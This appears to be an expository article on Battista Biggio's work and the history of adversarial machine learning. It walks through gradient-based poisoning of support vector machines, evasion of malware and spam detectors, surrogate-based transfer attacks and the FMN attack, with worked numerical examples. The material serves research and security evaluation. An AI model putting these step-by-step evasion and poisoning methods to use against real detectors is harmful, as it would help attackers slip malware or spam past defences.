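# Battista Biggio's influence on adversarial machine learning and the PRALab school

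## How did Biggio's poisoning and evasion attacks work?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Battista Biggio, a full professor at the University of Cagliari in Italy and a member of its Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory (PRALab), came to the field through spam filtering and malware detection. He earned his doctorate at Cagliari in 2010 and, according to his personal page, was a visiting researcher in Tübingen in 2011. He and two Tübingen researchers, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, wrote the 2012 paper on corrupting training data that later won a Test of Time Award. In 2013, he and a larger group published a second paper, on altering the inputs to a trained model.

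Both attacks target classifiers. A classifier assigns an object to a class based on its features, the numbers that describe it. For example, it might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a scanned digit as a 7 or a 1. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from labeled examples, called training data, by adjusting parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The gradient of a function records how fast its value changes when each input changes slightly, so it points in the direction of steepest increase. Learning algorithms commonly use gradients to improve the parameters, and Biggio's attacks use them to find damaging data.

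*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks by the stage at which they occur. In a poisoning attack, which happens during training, the attacker adds or changes training data so that the trained model makes errors. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

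### Poisoning a support vector machine

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier then common in security software. In its simplest form, an SVM computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign. Of the many boundaries that may separate two classes, the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points. It allows some training points to violate the margin, with a penalty set by a constant C.

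The attack depends on how a support vector machine computes its weights, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. The weights are a sum over training points, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the label of point i and αᵢ measures its influence. Points safely beyond the margin, called reserve points, have αᵢ = 0 and no influence. Margin support vectors sit exactly on the margin, with αᵢ between 0 and C. Error support vectors violate the margin and have the maximum value, αᵢ = C.

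Suppose the attacker may add one training point. Its label y_c stays fixed, and the attacker is free to choose its features x_c. To measure the damage, the attacker holds a separate validation set of clean labelled examples and adds up the hinge loss on them, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). This loss is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary with room to spare, and it rises in a straight line as the example slides towards the wrong side and past it. The attacker uses validation data because the aim is to make the SVM fail on examples it has not seen. In symbols:

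maximise over x_c: Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ·f\*(xₖ)), summed over the validation examples,

where f\* is the SVM that results from training on the original data plus (x_c, y_c).

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe poisoning as a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. The outer problem is the attacker's maximisation and the inner problem is the learner's training, so every candidate position for the poisoned point produces a different classifier. This makes the gradient hard to compute. An attacker could estimate it by changing one feature at a time and retraining after each change, but a 784-pixel digit image would require 784 retrainings for a single step.

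The SVM's optimality conditions offer a way round. A fully trained SVM satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations for the margin support vectors (yᵢ·f(xᵢ) = 1 for each of them) together with a balance condition over the whole training set (Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0). For reserve and error points the conditions are inequalities, and a tiny change does not break an inequality. Now let the attack point move very slightly, with no training point passing from one group to another. The equations have to hold after the move as well, so the α values and the constant b must shift by just enough to restore them. Differentiating the equations gives a linear system:

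Q_ss·∂α/∂u + α_c·∂Q_sc/∂u + y_s·∂b/∂u = 0

y_sᵀ·∂α/∂u = 0

Here u is one feature of the attack point, the subscript s runs over the margin support vectors, and each entry of Q is the inner product of two points multiplied by their labels. The middle term of the first line is the disturbance from moving the attack point. The terms on either side of it are the SVM's response, and they contain the only unknowns. Inverting one matrix therefore gives the rate at which the whole solution changes as the attack point moves, and the chain rule turns that rate into the gradient of the validation loss. Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio had used the same smooth dependence in 2001 to update an SVM as new examples arrive, and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used it to attack one.

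The algorithm is then a short loop:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data. Copy a point from the class under attack and flip its label; this is the first version of the attack point.
2. Retrain the SVM with the attack point included, starting from the previous solution to save time.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the attack point's features.
4. Move the attack point a small fixed distance along the gradient.
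5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the loss has almost ceased to rise.

The steps must be tiny because the derivation fails once a training point changes group. The starting point also matters because the gradient has α_c as a factor. If the attack point becomes a reserve point, α_c falls to zero and the search stalls. Even a successful search finds only a local maximum, so another position might harm the learner more. With a linear SVM, the loss can keep rising as the point moves further away, so the attacker must also confine the point to a bounded region.

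Nonlinear SVMs replace the inner product with a kernel, a function that measures similarity in a richer space of features. The same derivation works for them because the attack point enters the gradient only through the kernel's derivatives. The attack therefore produces an ordinary input, whereas earlier attacks of this kind on nonlinear learners placed their points in the richer space, which a real attacker cannot access.

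Biggio and colleagues first tested their gradient search on artificial two-dimensional data, with 25 training points per class. With only two dimensions, they could check the results by brute force, retraining the SVM for attack points all over the plane and mapping the resulting error. With a linear kernel, the search ended at a corner of the permitted box, as expected, because the loss is unbounded. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, in which similarity decays with distance, it reached a good local maximum that was also the point of highest classification error in the area.

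The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The task was to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each linear SVM learned from 100 training samples, the attacker held 500 validation samples, and the test set had about 2,000 images per digit. In the runs shown, a single added point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. In the altered images, a 7 labeled "1" lost the slant of its lower stroke and came to resemble a 1, and the bottom of the 9 grew rounder, like that of an 8.

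The attack begins with a randomly chosen point whose label the attacker has flipped, so the error at the first iteration shows the effect of a random label flip, and the increase after that comes from the optimisation. A random flip is a weak baseline, though, and one point among 101 has far more influence than one among a million. The 15–20% also comes from individual runs that the authors chose as examples. When they averaged over repeated random samples and added more points one at a time, the error grew steadily with the share of poisoned data, but the variance was high, which they attributed to the small data sets.

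The attacker in these experiments had perfect knowledge, including the exact training data, and could set the poisoned point's label, an assumption the paper lists as a practical limitation. The result shows that an attacker can use an SVM's dependence on a few influential points to calculate a poisoning attack. This takes a lot of computation because each step requires training a new classifier, and Biggio and Roli consider the closed-form version impractical for deep networks.

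### Evading a trained classifier

Evasion is mathematically simpler than poisoning because the attack does not change the classifier. The attacker solves a single optimisation problem, without the inner problem of retraining the classifier.

Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov prompted the work when they attacked their own detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files against an SVM with an RBF kernel, and they suspected that the kernel's transformation was too complicated for an attacker to invert. Biggio and Roli recall asking what would happen if somebody designed the attack specifically for a nonlinear classifier. They point out that the attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient of the classifier's score already gives the features to change and the direction to change them in. Šrndić and Laskov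 both joined Biggio and Roli on the paper that followed.

That paper, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, considers a classifier with a continuous score g(x). A score of zero or above means malicious and a score below zero means legitimate. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

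The distance d represents how difficult or damaging the changes are for the attacker. For spam, it might be the number of altered words, since altering too many would stop the message from selling anything. The limit d_max is the largest distance allowed, and raising it step by step produces a security evaluation curve, which plots the model's performance against the strength of the attack.

In the paper, the attacker lowers the score as far as the budget allows instead of stopping just below zero, because a defender could catch a borderline sample by shifting the threshold slightly. The attack uses gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient at the current sample and moves the sample a fixed distance in the opposite direction. If the move exceeds the budget, the algorithm brings the sample back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when a further step yields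 almost no improvement. For whole-number features, such as counts, it picks the allowed change that best aligns with the gradient. The attack can be applied to any classifier whose score has a computable gradient.

A small example with invented weights shows the procedure on a linear classifier. Let a detector count three features of a file and compute

g(x) = 1.5x₁ − 1.0x₂ − 0.4x₃ − 0.5,

and let a malicious file have the counts (3, 1, 0). Its score is 4.5 − 1.0 − 0 − 0.5 = 3.0, so the detector flags it. The gradient of a linear score is simply its weight vector, here (1.5, −1.0, −0.4), and it is the same everywhere. Reducing x₁ would lower the score fastest, but suppose the attacker can only add things to the file. The best remaining choice is x₂, where each addition takes off 1.0. With a budget of four additions the score runs 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0, −1.0, and the fourth addition gets the file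 through. Dividing the four equally between x₂ and x₃ would leave the score at 0.2 and the file would still fail. Now suppose that x₂ cannot exceed 3. After two additions the score is 1.0 and the attacker must turn to x₃, which needs three more to reach −0.2. That makes five additions, one more than the budget permits.

The experiment on real PDF files followed much the same rules. The researchers took 500 malicious files from a public malware collection and 500 benign ones from the web, and described each file by how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so they allowed only additions. They randomly split the files into training and test sets of 500 each, repeated this five times, and set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of benign files. Then they measured how many malicious files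 escaped detection as the limit on added keywords rose from 0 to 50.

The attack almost always succeeded against linear SVMs with as few as 5 to 10 additions, whatever the value of C. As in the invented example, the gradient was constant, so the attacker kept adding to the single most useful feature until its count hit the upper limit, then moved to the next. SVMs with an RBF kernel resisted longer, though their error also rose as more additions were allowed. An earlier attack on a nonlinear SVM had almost completely failed, but these results showed that its failure was no evidence of security against an attack designed for that kind of classifier.

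### Flat regions and the pull towards legitimate samples

Neural networks at first looked much more robust than either type of SVM. The paper traced this to the shape of their score. The networks had one hidden layer and a sigmoid output, which maps every value to between 0 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. The gradient of the score g has g(1 − g) as a factor. For a file rated malicious with a score of 0.999, this factor is about 0.001, so a small step hardly changes the score and the search stops, and for many malicious files the descent could not begin.

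The remedy was a term already in the authors' objective for a related reason. Training data constrain a classifier only where there are data. In empty regions of the feature space the score may take almost any value, and plain gradient descent can wander into such a region and get stuck there, with the sample still on the malicious side. The full objective is therefore

minimise g(x) − (λ/n)·Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

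where the sum runs over n known legitimate samples. The function k is largest when x is close to xᵢ and fades with distance, at a rate that the bandwidth h controls. The sum is thus an estimate of how densely legitimate samples lie around x. Subtracting it rewards the attacker for moving towards them, and the weight λ sets how strong the pull is. The authors call this the mimicry component.

In a demonstration on digits, the attacker altered an image of a 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7. With λ = 0, the score fell quickly and the resulting image fooled the classifier, though it looked only faintly like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the image became a recognisable blend of the two digits.

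On the PDF files, the mimicry term had mixed results. It made the attack on linear SVMs less successful, because following the classifier's score alone already worked and the pull towards legitimate files only lengthened the path. For SVMs with an RBF kernel, it raised the success rate when the attacker had perfect knowledge. The gain was clearest for neural networks, where the term gave the search a direction in places where the score gave none. The networks had seemed robust because the search stopped before it reached evasive files that were within range.

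Later researchers had the same problem with other networks. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examines a proposal to protect networks by driving their units into the flat parts of their response curves. Attacks on those networks failed because of numerical limits in computing the gradient, and worked again once a simple trick made the gradient estimates more stable. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) discusses a variant that takes the gradient from the inputs to the network's final softmax layer, which converts them to probabilities, so that a flat output cannot hide the gradient. This fixes the gradient itself, whereas the mimicry term added a second source of guidance.

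### Attacking a model through a surrogate

The 2013 paper also tested attackers with limited knowledge, who know the features and the type of classifier but have neither the trained model nor its training data. Such an attacker cannot compute g(x), so they train a stand-in, called a surrogate classifier, on data from a similar source, such as spam and ordinary mail from another account. If the real classifier answers queries, the attacker can label this data with its decisions, so that the surrogate also learns its mistakes. The attacker then runs the same gradient descent on the surrogate's score and submits the result to the real system. Success depends on transferability, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work against another. The mimicry term may help here too, because a surrogate trained on few examples is least reliable where data are sparse.

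In the PDF experiment, the surrogates learned from 100 samples, a fifth as many as the target. Without the mimicry term, attacks designed on the surrogates succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge. The conditions favored the attacker, since the 100 samples came from the same collection of files as the target's training data and the surrogate was of the same type as the target. Access to the target's classifications mattered little. The researchers obtained similar results when they trained the surrogates on the files' true labels, because the detectors classified nearly all of the unaltered test files correctly and their classifications therefore added almost no information.

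## Who deserves credit for the early work, and how has it been recognised?

Many accounts of adversarial machine learning begin in 2014, when Christian Szegedy and co-authors presented their finding that tiny changes to a picture can fool a deep neural network. Biggio and Roli wrote *Wild Patterns*, released as a preprint in 2017 and published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2018, partly to correct that date. They argued that the field was well established before 2014 and that researchers who came to it through deep learning rediscovered things security researchers already knew.

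### The case for an earlier start

Their history starts with spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word, so the attacker starts with the words that have the largest weights, misspelling those typical of spam and inserting those typical of legitimate mail. Dalvi's group also proposed defending the filter by repeatedly retraining it on simulated attacks. Biggio and Roli see little difference between this and adversarial training, now one of the main defences for deep networks. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which sorted attacks into those on the training data and those on the finished model.

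Biggio and Roli are clearly right that the field predates 2014. The machine learning conference NIPS hosted a workshop on it in 2007, and AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017. The name is also older than 2014, since Biggio and colleagues cite a 2011 paper called *Adversarial Machine Learning* in their evasion paper.

Their charge of rediscovery is harder to assess. In one of their examples, deep-learning researchers proposed a defence called distillation, which hides the gradient that an attacker needs. Others broke it by attacking a smoother stand-in model, or surrogate classifier, and using the resulting samples against the original. Biggio and Roli see this as a rediscovery of the limited-knowledge attack of 2013. They make the same point about projected gradient attacks, now a standard test for deep networks. These attacks limit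 how much a sample can be changed, as the 2013 algorithm did.

Their other main example concerns how far an attacker should go. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that produces an error:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one and f the classifier's decision. The 2013 evasion attack instead sought the lowest score within a fixed budget. Biggio and Roli consider the smallest change useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but a poor test of security. Later events supported them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used high-confidence examples to break several defences that their designers had proposed against minimally altered ones.

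Biggio and Roli also write that a security evaluation curve ensures that performance will fall by no more than a known amount at a given attack strength. This claim is too strong because the curve shows the damage from only one attack. A gradient search can get stuck, as it did on the neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment, and a better attack may do more damage.

These parallels show who had an idea earlier, but not that later researchers took it from Cagliari. Biggio and Roli describe the rediscoveries as independent. They have a stake in who gets credit, since several of the neglected results are their own, but their chronology gives the founding role to Dalvi, Lowd and Meek.

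### Two discoveries, three months apart

In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, presented in San Diego in February 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their nonlinear SVM resisted evasion almost completely. This puzzling result led to the 2013 attack. The Cagliari group had already treated the evasion of linear classifiers as an optimisation problem, and it now did the same for nonlinear ones. Biggio and colleagues presented the attack at a conference in Prague that September. Šrndić and Laskov later used it against PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust, and found them vulnerable.

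Szegedy and co-authors posted their preprint on 21 December 2013, just under three months after the Prague conference. They presented the peer-reviewed version in Banff in April 2014. The Prague paper came first by either date, but the timeline in *Wild Patterns* dates all work by peer-reviewed publication, which puts the two papers in different years and more than doubles the gap between them.

The second group, Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues, wanted to understand what image networks learn and was not studying security. For *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli the group had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. A network that classified new images accurately could still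 fail on an image that looked identical to one it got right. Szegedy and colleagues speculated that such inputs are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, but that one still lies near virtually every test image, much as there are rational numbers near every real number.

Spam with altered words and a PDF file with ten extra keywords pose no such puzzle. The changes to the digits in the 2013 evasion paper were also visible.

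Szegedy's group also went further on transferability. In one experiment they split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three small networks. They altered test digits until the first network misclassified all of them, then tested the other two networks on the same digits. The one with a different architecture, trained on the same half, got 26.2% wrong, and the one with the original architecture, trained on the other half, got 5.9% wrong. Both misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits. With larger distortions, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size left them below 3%. In the PDF experiment, the surrogates had been of the same type as their targets, and Biggio and Roli claim the first demonstration of transfer only for that setting.

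Szegedy's paper cites 13 works, none of them from the security literature. Biggio and Roli call the two results a "parallel discovery" that began from different premises, and Vassilev and colleagues also describe them as independent in the NIST taxonomy.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an adversarial example, a term that Szegedy's group introduced. The spam messages of 2004 qualify if the term covers any input altered to cause a misclassification. If the input must also look unchanged to a person, Szegedy's group deserves the credit for finding such examples in deep networks. Still, the two lines of work were closer than this difference suggests. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that people often mistook the problem for a flaw specific to deep networks, "even though linear classifiers have the same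 problem".

### What was new in 2012 and 2013

Biggio writes on his personal page that his team was the first to formalise attacks on machine learning models as optimisation problems and the first to demonstrate gradient-based evasion and poisoning.

The claim about optimisation is too broad. In the evasion paper, Biggio and colleagues credit Laskov and Marius Kloft with suggesting in 2009 that an attacker's goal should be a function to maximise or minimise. They also describe earlier work that treated learner and attacker as opponents in a game, each trying to reduce its own loss.

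The claim about gradients is better supported. According to the same paper, previous evasion attacks had dealt only with linear classifiers and "convex-inducing" ones, for which one of the two classes fills a region without dents or holes. The 2013 attack needed only a gradient. Biggio and his colleagues took the idea from a technique for kernel classifiers that Polina Golland had published in 2002, and they added its use as an attack.

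Two other claims about the 2013 paper are wrong. Biggio and Roli write that it contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear learning algorithms, but the digit demonstration attacked an SVM with a linear kernel, and the nonlinear results came from the PDF files. An article by the University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov is a professor, describes the 2013 attack as the first that could bypass a trained model, but spam attacks had done that in 2004.

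Poisoning has a longer history too. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, when Roberto Perdisci and co-authors generated fake network traffic to mislead a system that creates signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and others got a spam filter to block legitimate email by sending it messages full of words from ordinary mail. A year later Benjamin Rubinstein, Nelson and others poisoned a detector of abnormal network traffic by adding meaningless traffic to its training data.

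In the 2012 paper, Biggio and colleagues state that earlier researchers had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors, but the 2008 attack on a spam filter, which they cite, contradicts this. They cite it as an example of an attacker using substitute training data, so this part of the surrogate idea also predates 2013. Their advance was to optimise the poisoned point and to attack a more complex learner, the SVM.

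That advance owed a great deal to Biggio's co-authors. The 2012 paper cites four earlier papers on poisoning, and Nelson or Laskov is an author of each. The only earlier work by Biggio that it cites is on combining classifiers to make a system more robust. According to the University of Liechtenstein article, the question behind the paper dates from 2011, when Biggio, Nelson and Laskov were working together in Tübingen and wondered whether the attacks on simple learners would also work on mainstream ones. The three also published *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), which considers an attacker who corrupts training labels and proposes a correction to the kernel as a defence. Biggio is the first author of both papers, but author order doesn't show who had which idea, and the publication record makes it hard to credit the poisoning attack to one person.

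Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) also posed poisoning as an optimisation problem in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, published that August, about two months after the poisoning paper. Their attacker has a limited budget and looks for the labels whose reversal does the most harm.

### How others assign the credit

The 2013 evasion paper is well recognised among researchers who specialise in attacks. Carlini (2018) lists it first among the preliminary papers in a reading list for newcomers to adversarial examples, last updated in 2019. Severi and Oprea (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, the notes for a Northeastern University course, present the Biggio and Szegedy papers as the first in the literature and as simultaneous discoveries that small manipulations of an input can defeat a classifier. This is generous to both groups, since it leaves out the earlier spam work.

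The 2025 NIST taxonomy, which Alina Oprea also co-wrote, includes the spam work and goes back further, to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. It lists that paper under evasion, although Kearns and Li studied malicious errors in training examples, which is closer to poisoning. It credits Biggio's group and Szegedy's equally for gradient-based evasion. Because Oprea co-wrote both documents, their assessments are not independent.

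Outside that circle, accounts of the field often still begin with deep networks. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gave a talk on Szegedy's paper in November 2014. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he called the paper the first on what people had come to call adversarial examples. His much longer reading list, *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), last updated in July 2025, ranks Szegedy's paper among the most important and contains nothing by Biggio.

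The theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy's group with the first empirical observation of such perturbations. That attribution is fair, because the paper is about changes too small for a person to notice. A popular explainer from May 2026, TDWI's *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, is harder to defend. It begins with a picture of a panda that a network mistakes for a gibbon, dates the discovery to 2013, and credits it with opening the field. The panda example in fact comes from the December 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Nine years after *Wild Patterns* first appeared, its correction has reached specialists far more than general readers.

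### Awards and citations

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* received the most prominent award, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) Test of Time Award, in July 2022. ICML gives the award each year to a paper it published ten years before, and it chose this one from the 244 papers of 2012. ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022) names Biggio, Nelson and Laskov together.

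According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered the paper one of the earliest and most influential on poisoning, and judged that it had started the thorough investigation of the problem and inspired significant later work. The phrase "one of the earliest" fits the record. Biggio's award lecture also acknowledged earlier work, describing the attacks of 2006–2010 on simpler models and presenting the SVM as the next challenge. The award does not help settle the dispute with the deep-learning account, which is about evasion rather than poisoning.

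*Wild Patterns* won the 2021 best paper award and medal of *Pattern Recognition*. Biggio was an associate editor of the journal from 2017 to 2023, so the award came from a journal with which he had close ties. He also lists a 2022 Google research award in security and privacy and his 2025 election as a Fellow of the IEEE, the international engineering society. Those two honours recognise a body of work, not either early paper specifically.

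As of April 2025, Biggio's page listed more than 17,000 Google Scholar citations and an h-index of 51, meaning that 51 of his publications had at least 51 citations each. The citation total covers more than 100 papers, most of them co-authored, and does not show how to divide the credit between Biggio and his co-authors.

It also reflects the growth of the field. In 2017 Biggio and Roli counted over 150 preprints on adversarial examples from the previous two years. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 on adversarial machine learning as a whole between 2021 and July 2024. The two counts differ in scope, but the increase is still large. Biggio and Roli attribute the surge of interest to the discovery by Szegedy's group. Early papers gain citations as a field grows, whether or not newcomers use their methods.

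Citations show that many researchers regard the work as a reference point, but they do not distinguish a paper that builds on an attack from one that mentions it in an opening sentence. Severi and Oprea observe that modern evasion attacks leave out the mimicry term, perhaps because today's data sets are larger and cover the space more evenly, yet a citation of the 2013 paper counts the same whether or not the citing paper uses the term. Citation counts also cannot show what would have happened without the two papers. Xiao's group followed within about two months and Szegedy's within three, so other researchers would probably have arrived at optimised attacks on training data and on trained models fairly soon.

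## What have Fabio Roli, Biggio's students and their co-authors added?

Much of Biggio's later work with Fabio Roli, doctoral students and outside co-authors deals with how to choose a classifier and how to judge whether a defence is any good. Designers cannot settle either question from an attack that works on one classifier.

### Roli's laboratory and its model of the attacker

Roli founded PRALab in 1996 and directs it. Its original speciality was multiple classifier systems, which combine the decisions of several classifiers. According to its own timeline, the lab held the first of 12 international workshops on them in 2000. The lab also works on biometrics, and since 2009 it has organised a competition in detecting fake fingerprints every two years, as Pintor, Orrú and colleagues (2023) report in *Cybersecurity and AI*.

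The two interests meet in systems that identify a person by both fingerprint and face. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014, found that an impostor could sometimes get in by faking only one trait, although many people had believed that both were necessary. They used scores from 517 users and set the combined system to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. An impostor with a simulated perfect copy of the right face then got in 10% of the time, and one with a simulated perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. Biggio and his co-authors acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

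This was one of three examples of a general procedure. Ordinary testing relies on future data resembling the data collected during design, but an attacker deliberately makes them differ. The designer should therefore simulate attacks before releasing the system, starting with a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal might be to get malicious samples accepted, shut out legitimate users or extract private information. The attacker may know about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the system. Capability means which data the attacker can change, and by how much. The designer then uses this description to work out the attacker's best strategy, alters the data accordingly and draws a security evaluation curve.

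Biggio, Fumera and Roli took their attack categories from an existing taxonomy. They added a way to specify the attacker's knowledge piece by piece and a single procedure that covers attacks on both training data and inputs.

A small invented example shows why the more accurate classifier can be the less secure choice. Two spam filters look for the same five suspicious words, with xᵢ equal to 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is not. Each flags a message that scores zero or more:

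filter A: 5x₁ + 0.5(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) − 3

filter B: 1.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) − 3

Suppose the first word is by far the best sign of spam, so that A classifies 99% of ordinary mail correctly and B only 98%. A message with all five words scores 4 on A and 4.5 on B. If the spammer misspells the first word, the score on A drops to −1 and the message gets through. The same change lowers the score on B only to 3, and the spammer has to misspell four words in total to get the message through.

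The researchers found a real case in a detector of abnormal network traffic, an SVM with an RBF kernel that learns from normal packets only. On clean data, the detector was slightly more accurate when the kernel made similarity fall quickly with distance than when it made similarity fall slowly. Once planted packets made up about 1% of the training data, the slweaker falloff was more accurate, and its accuracy hardly changed until planted packets exceeded 30%. With the quick falloff, the SVM's score peaks around each training point, including the planted ones, so intrusions that resemble planted packets pass as normal.

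The authors chose the two settings to make the point, and they gave the planted packets and the later intrusions identical features. Accuracy and security need not conflict, either. In their spam test, eight filters performed almost equally well on unaltered mail, but a logistic regression filter using 20,000 words held up best as spammers changed more words.

Spreading the weight over many features, as filter B does, became one of the lab's defences. For Android malware detection, Ambra Demontis and others capped the size of each weight, which forces an attacker to change more features of an app.

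### Why attacks transfer

Demontis wrote a doctoral thesis at Cagliari, *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), with Roli and Biggio as advisors. The surrogate experiment of 2013 used a surrogate and a target of the same type, which left open what makes an attack carry over to a different model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), Demontis's best-known study, addresses that question and was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. Three of its eight authors were at Northeastern University, including Alina Oprea, so the favourable accounts of Biggio's work in the NIST taxonomy and the Northeastern lecture notes come partly from a co-author.

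Suppose the attacker may change an input by a vector δ of length at most ε. For a small change, the target's loss rises by about δ·∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss. The attacker cannot see this gradient and follows the surrogate's gradient instead. The rise is then

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ,

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the target's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5. If the surrogate's gradient points along the first feature only, cos θ is 0.6. A change of length 1 then raises the target's loss by 3, while an attacker with perfect knowledge could have raised it by 5.

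The formula contains two of the study's three factors, the size of the target's gradient and the alignment between target and surrogate. The third is variability, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point changes when it is trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of the surrogate that the target does not share.

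To test this, the researchers trained six types of classifier, including SVMs, neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees), to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker never queried the target. They made a simple and a complex version of each type, mostly by varying regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's function smooth. They then averaged the three measures over many inputs and compared them with the error the attacks caused.

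Within each type of model that the gradient attack could target directly, the simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted better. Attacks built on simple surrogates also transferred better on average, even when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. The more closely the surrogate's gradient aligned with the target's, the more the attack on the surrogate resembled the best attack on the target. Earlier researchers had observed the connection between gradient angle and transfer, and the formula explains it. A test on Android malware, in which the attacker could add up to 30 features to each app, gave mostly the same results.

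Random forests were the exception. On digits, attacks designed against other models fooled them easily. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack changed nearly every pixel, so it was likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. The forests were much harder to fool on Android apps, where the attack changed only a few features.

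For poisoning, by contrast, the best surrogates were generally about as complex as the target, so an attacker gains by finding out how strongly the target is regularised. The evidence for this is weaker, because simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly on a set of face photographs with 300 training images.

The study gives attackers a rule of thumb more than a way to predict success, because measuring alignment requires the target's gradient, which such an attacker doesn't have. Gradient size and variability can also be compared only between models of the same type.

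### Faster attacks, and attacks that fail

Maura Pintor, an assistant professor at Cagliari, works on attack algorithms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a model err. If an evaluator knows the smallest successful change for every input, one run of the attack is enough to draw the whole security evaluation curve. That makes the attack useful for security evaluation, even though Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the paper, had called the smallest change a poor test of security.

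The algorithm limits the size of the change to ε and adjusts ε as it runs. Its loss L is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so L is negative when the model misclassifies the input.

1. Start from the original input. Estimate the distance to the decision boundary by dividing L by the size of its gradient, and set ε accordingly.
2. Move the input a step in the direction that lowers L. If the change is now larger than ε, shrink it to fit, and keep every pixel within its legal range.
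3. If the model errs, save the input if it is the closest one so far, and reduce ε by a small percentage.
4. If the model is right again, increase ε by a small percentage.
5. Repeat with ever smaller steps, and return the closest input that fooled the model.

The input thus moves back and forth across the boundary while sliding towards the nearest point on it. The idea of adjusting the limit comes from an earlier attack called DDN, which worked only for ordinary straight-line distance. Pintor's version also works when the attacker limits the number of altered pixels, the sum of the changes or the largest single change.

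On digits and small colour photographs, FMN often needed between a half and a fifth as many queries to the model as its rivals. It reduced one defended model's accuracy under attack to 65.5%, below the 67.9% its designers had claimed. Its advantage was clearest when the attack limited the number of altered pixels or the sum of the changes. On the other two measures it only matched the best existing attacks, and noisy or flat gradients could still slow it down. *HO-FMN* (2024) extends the method by searching for its best settings.

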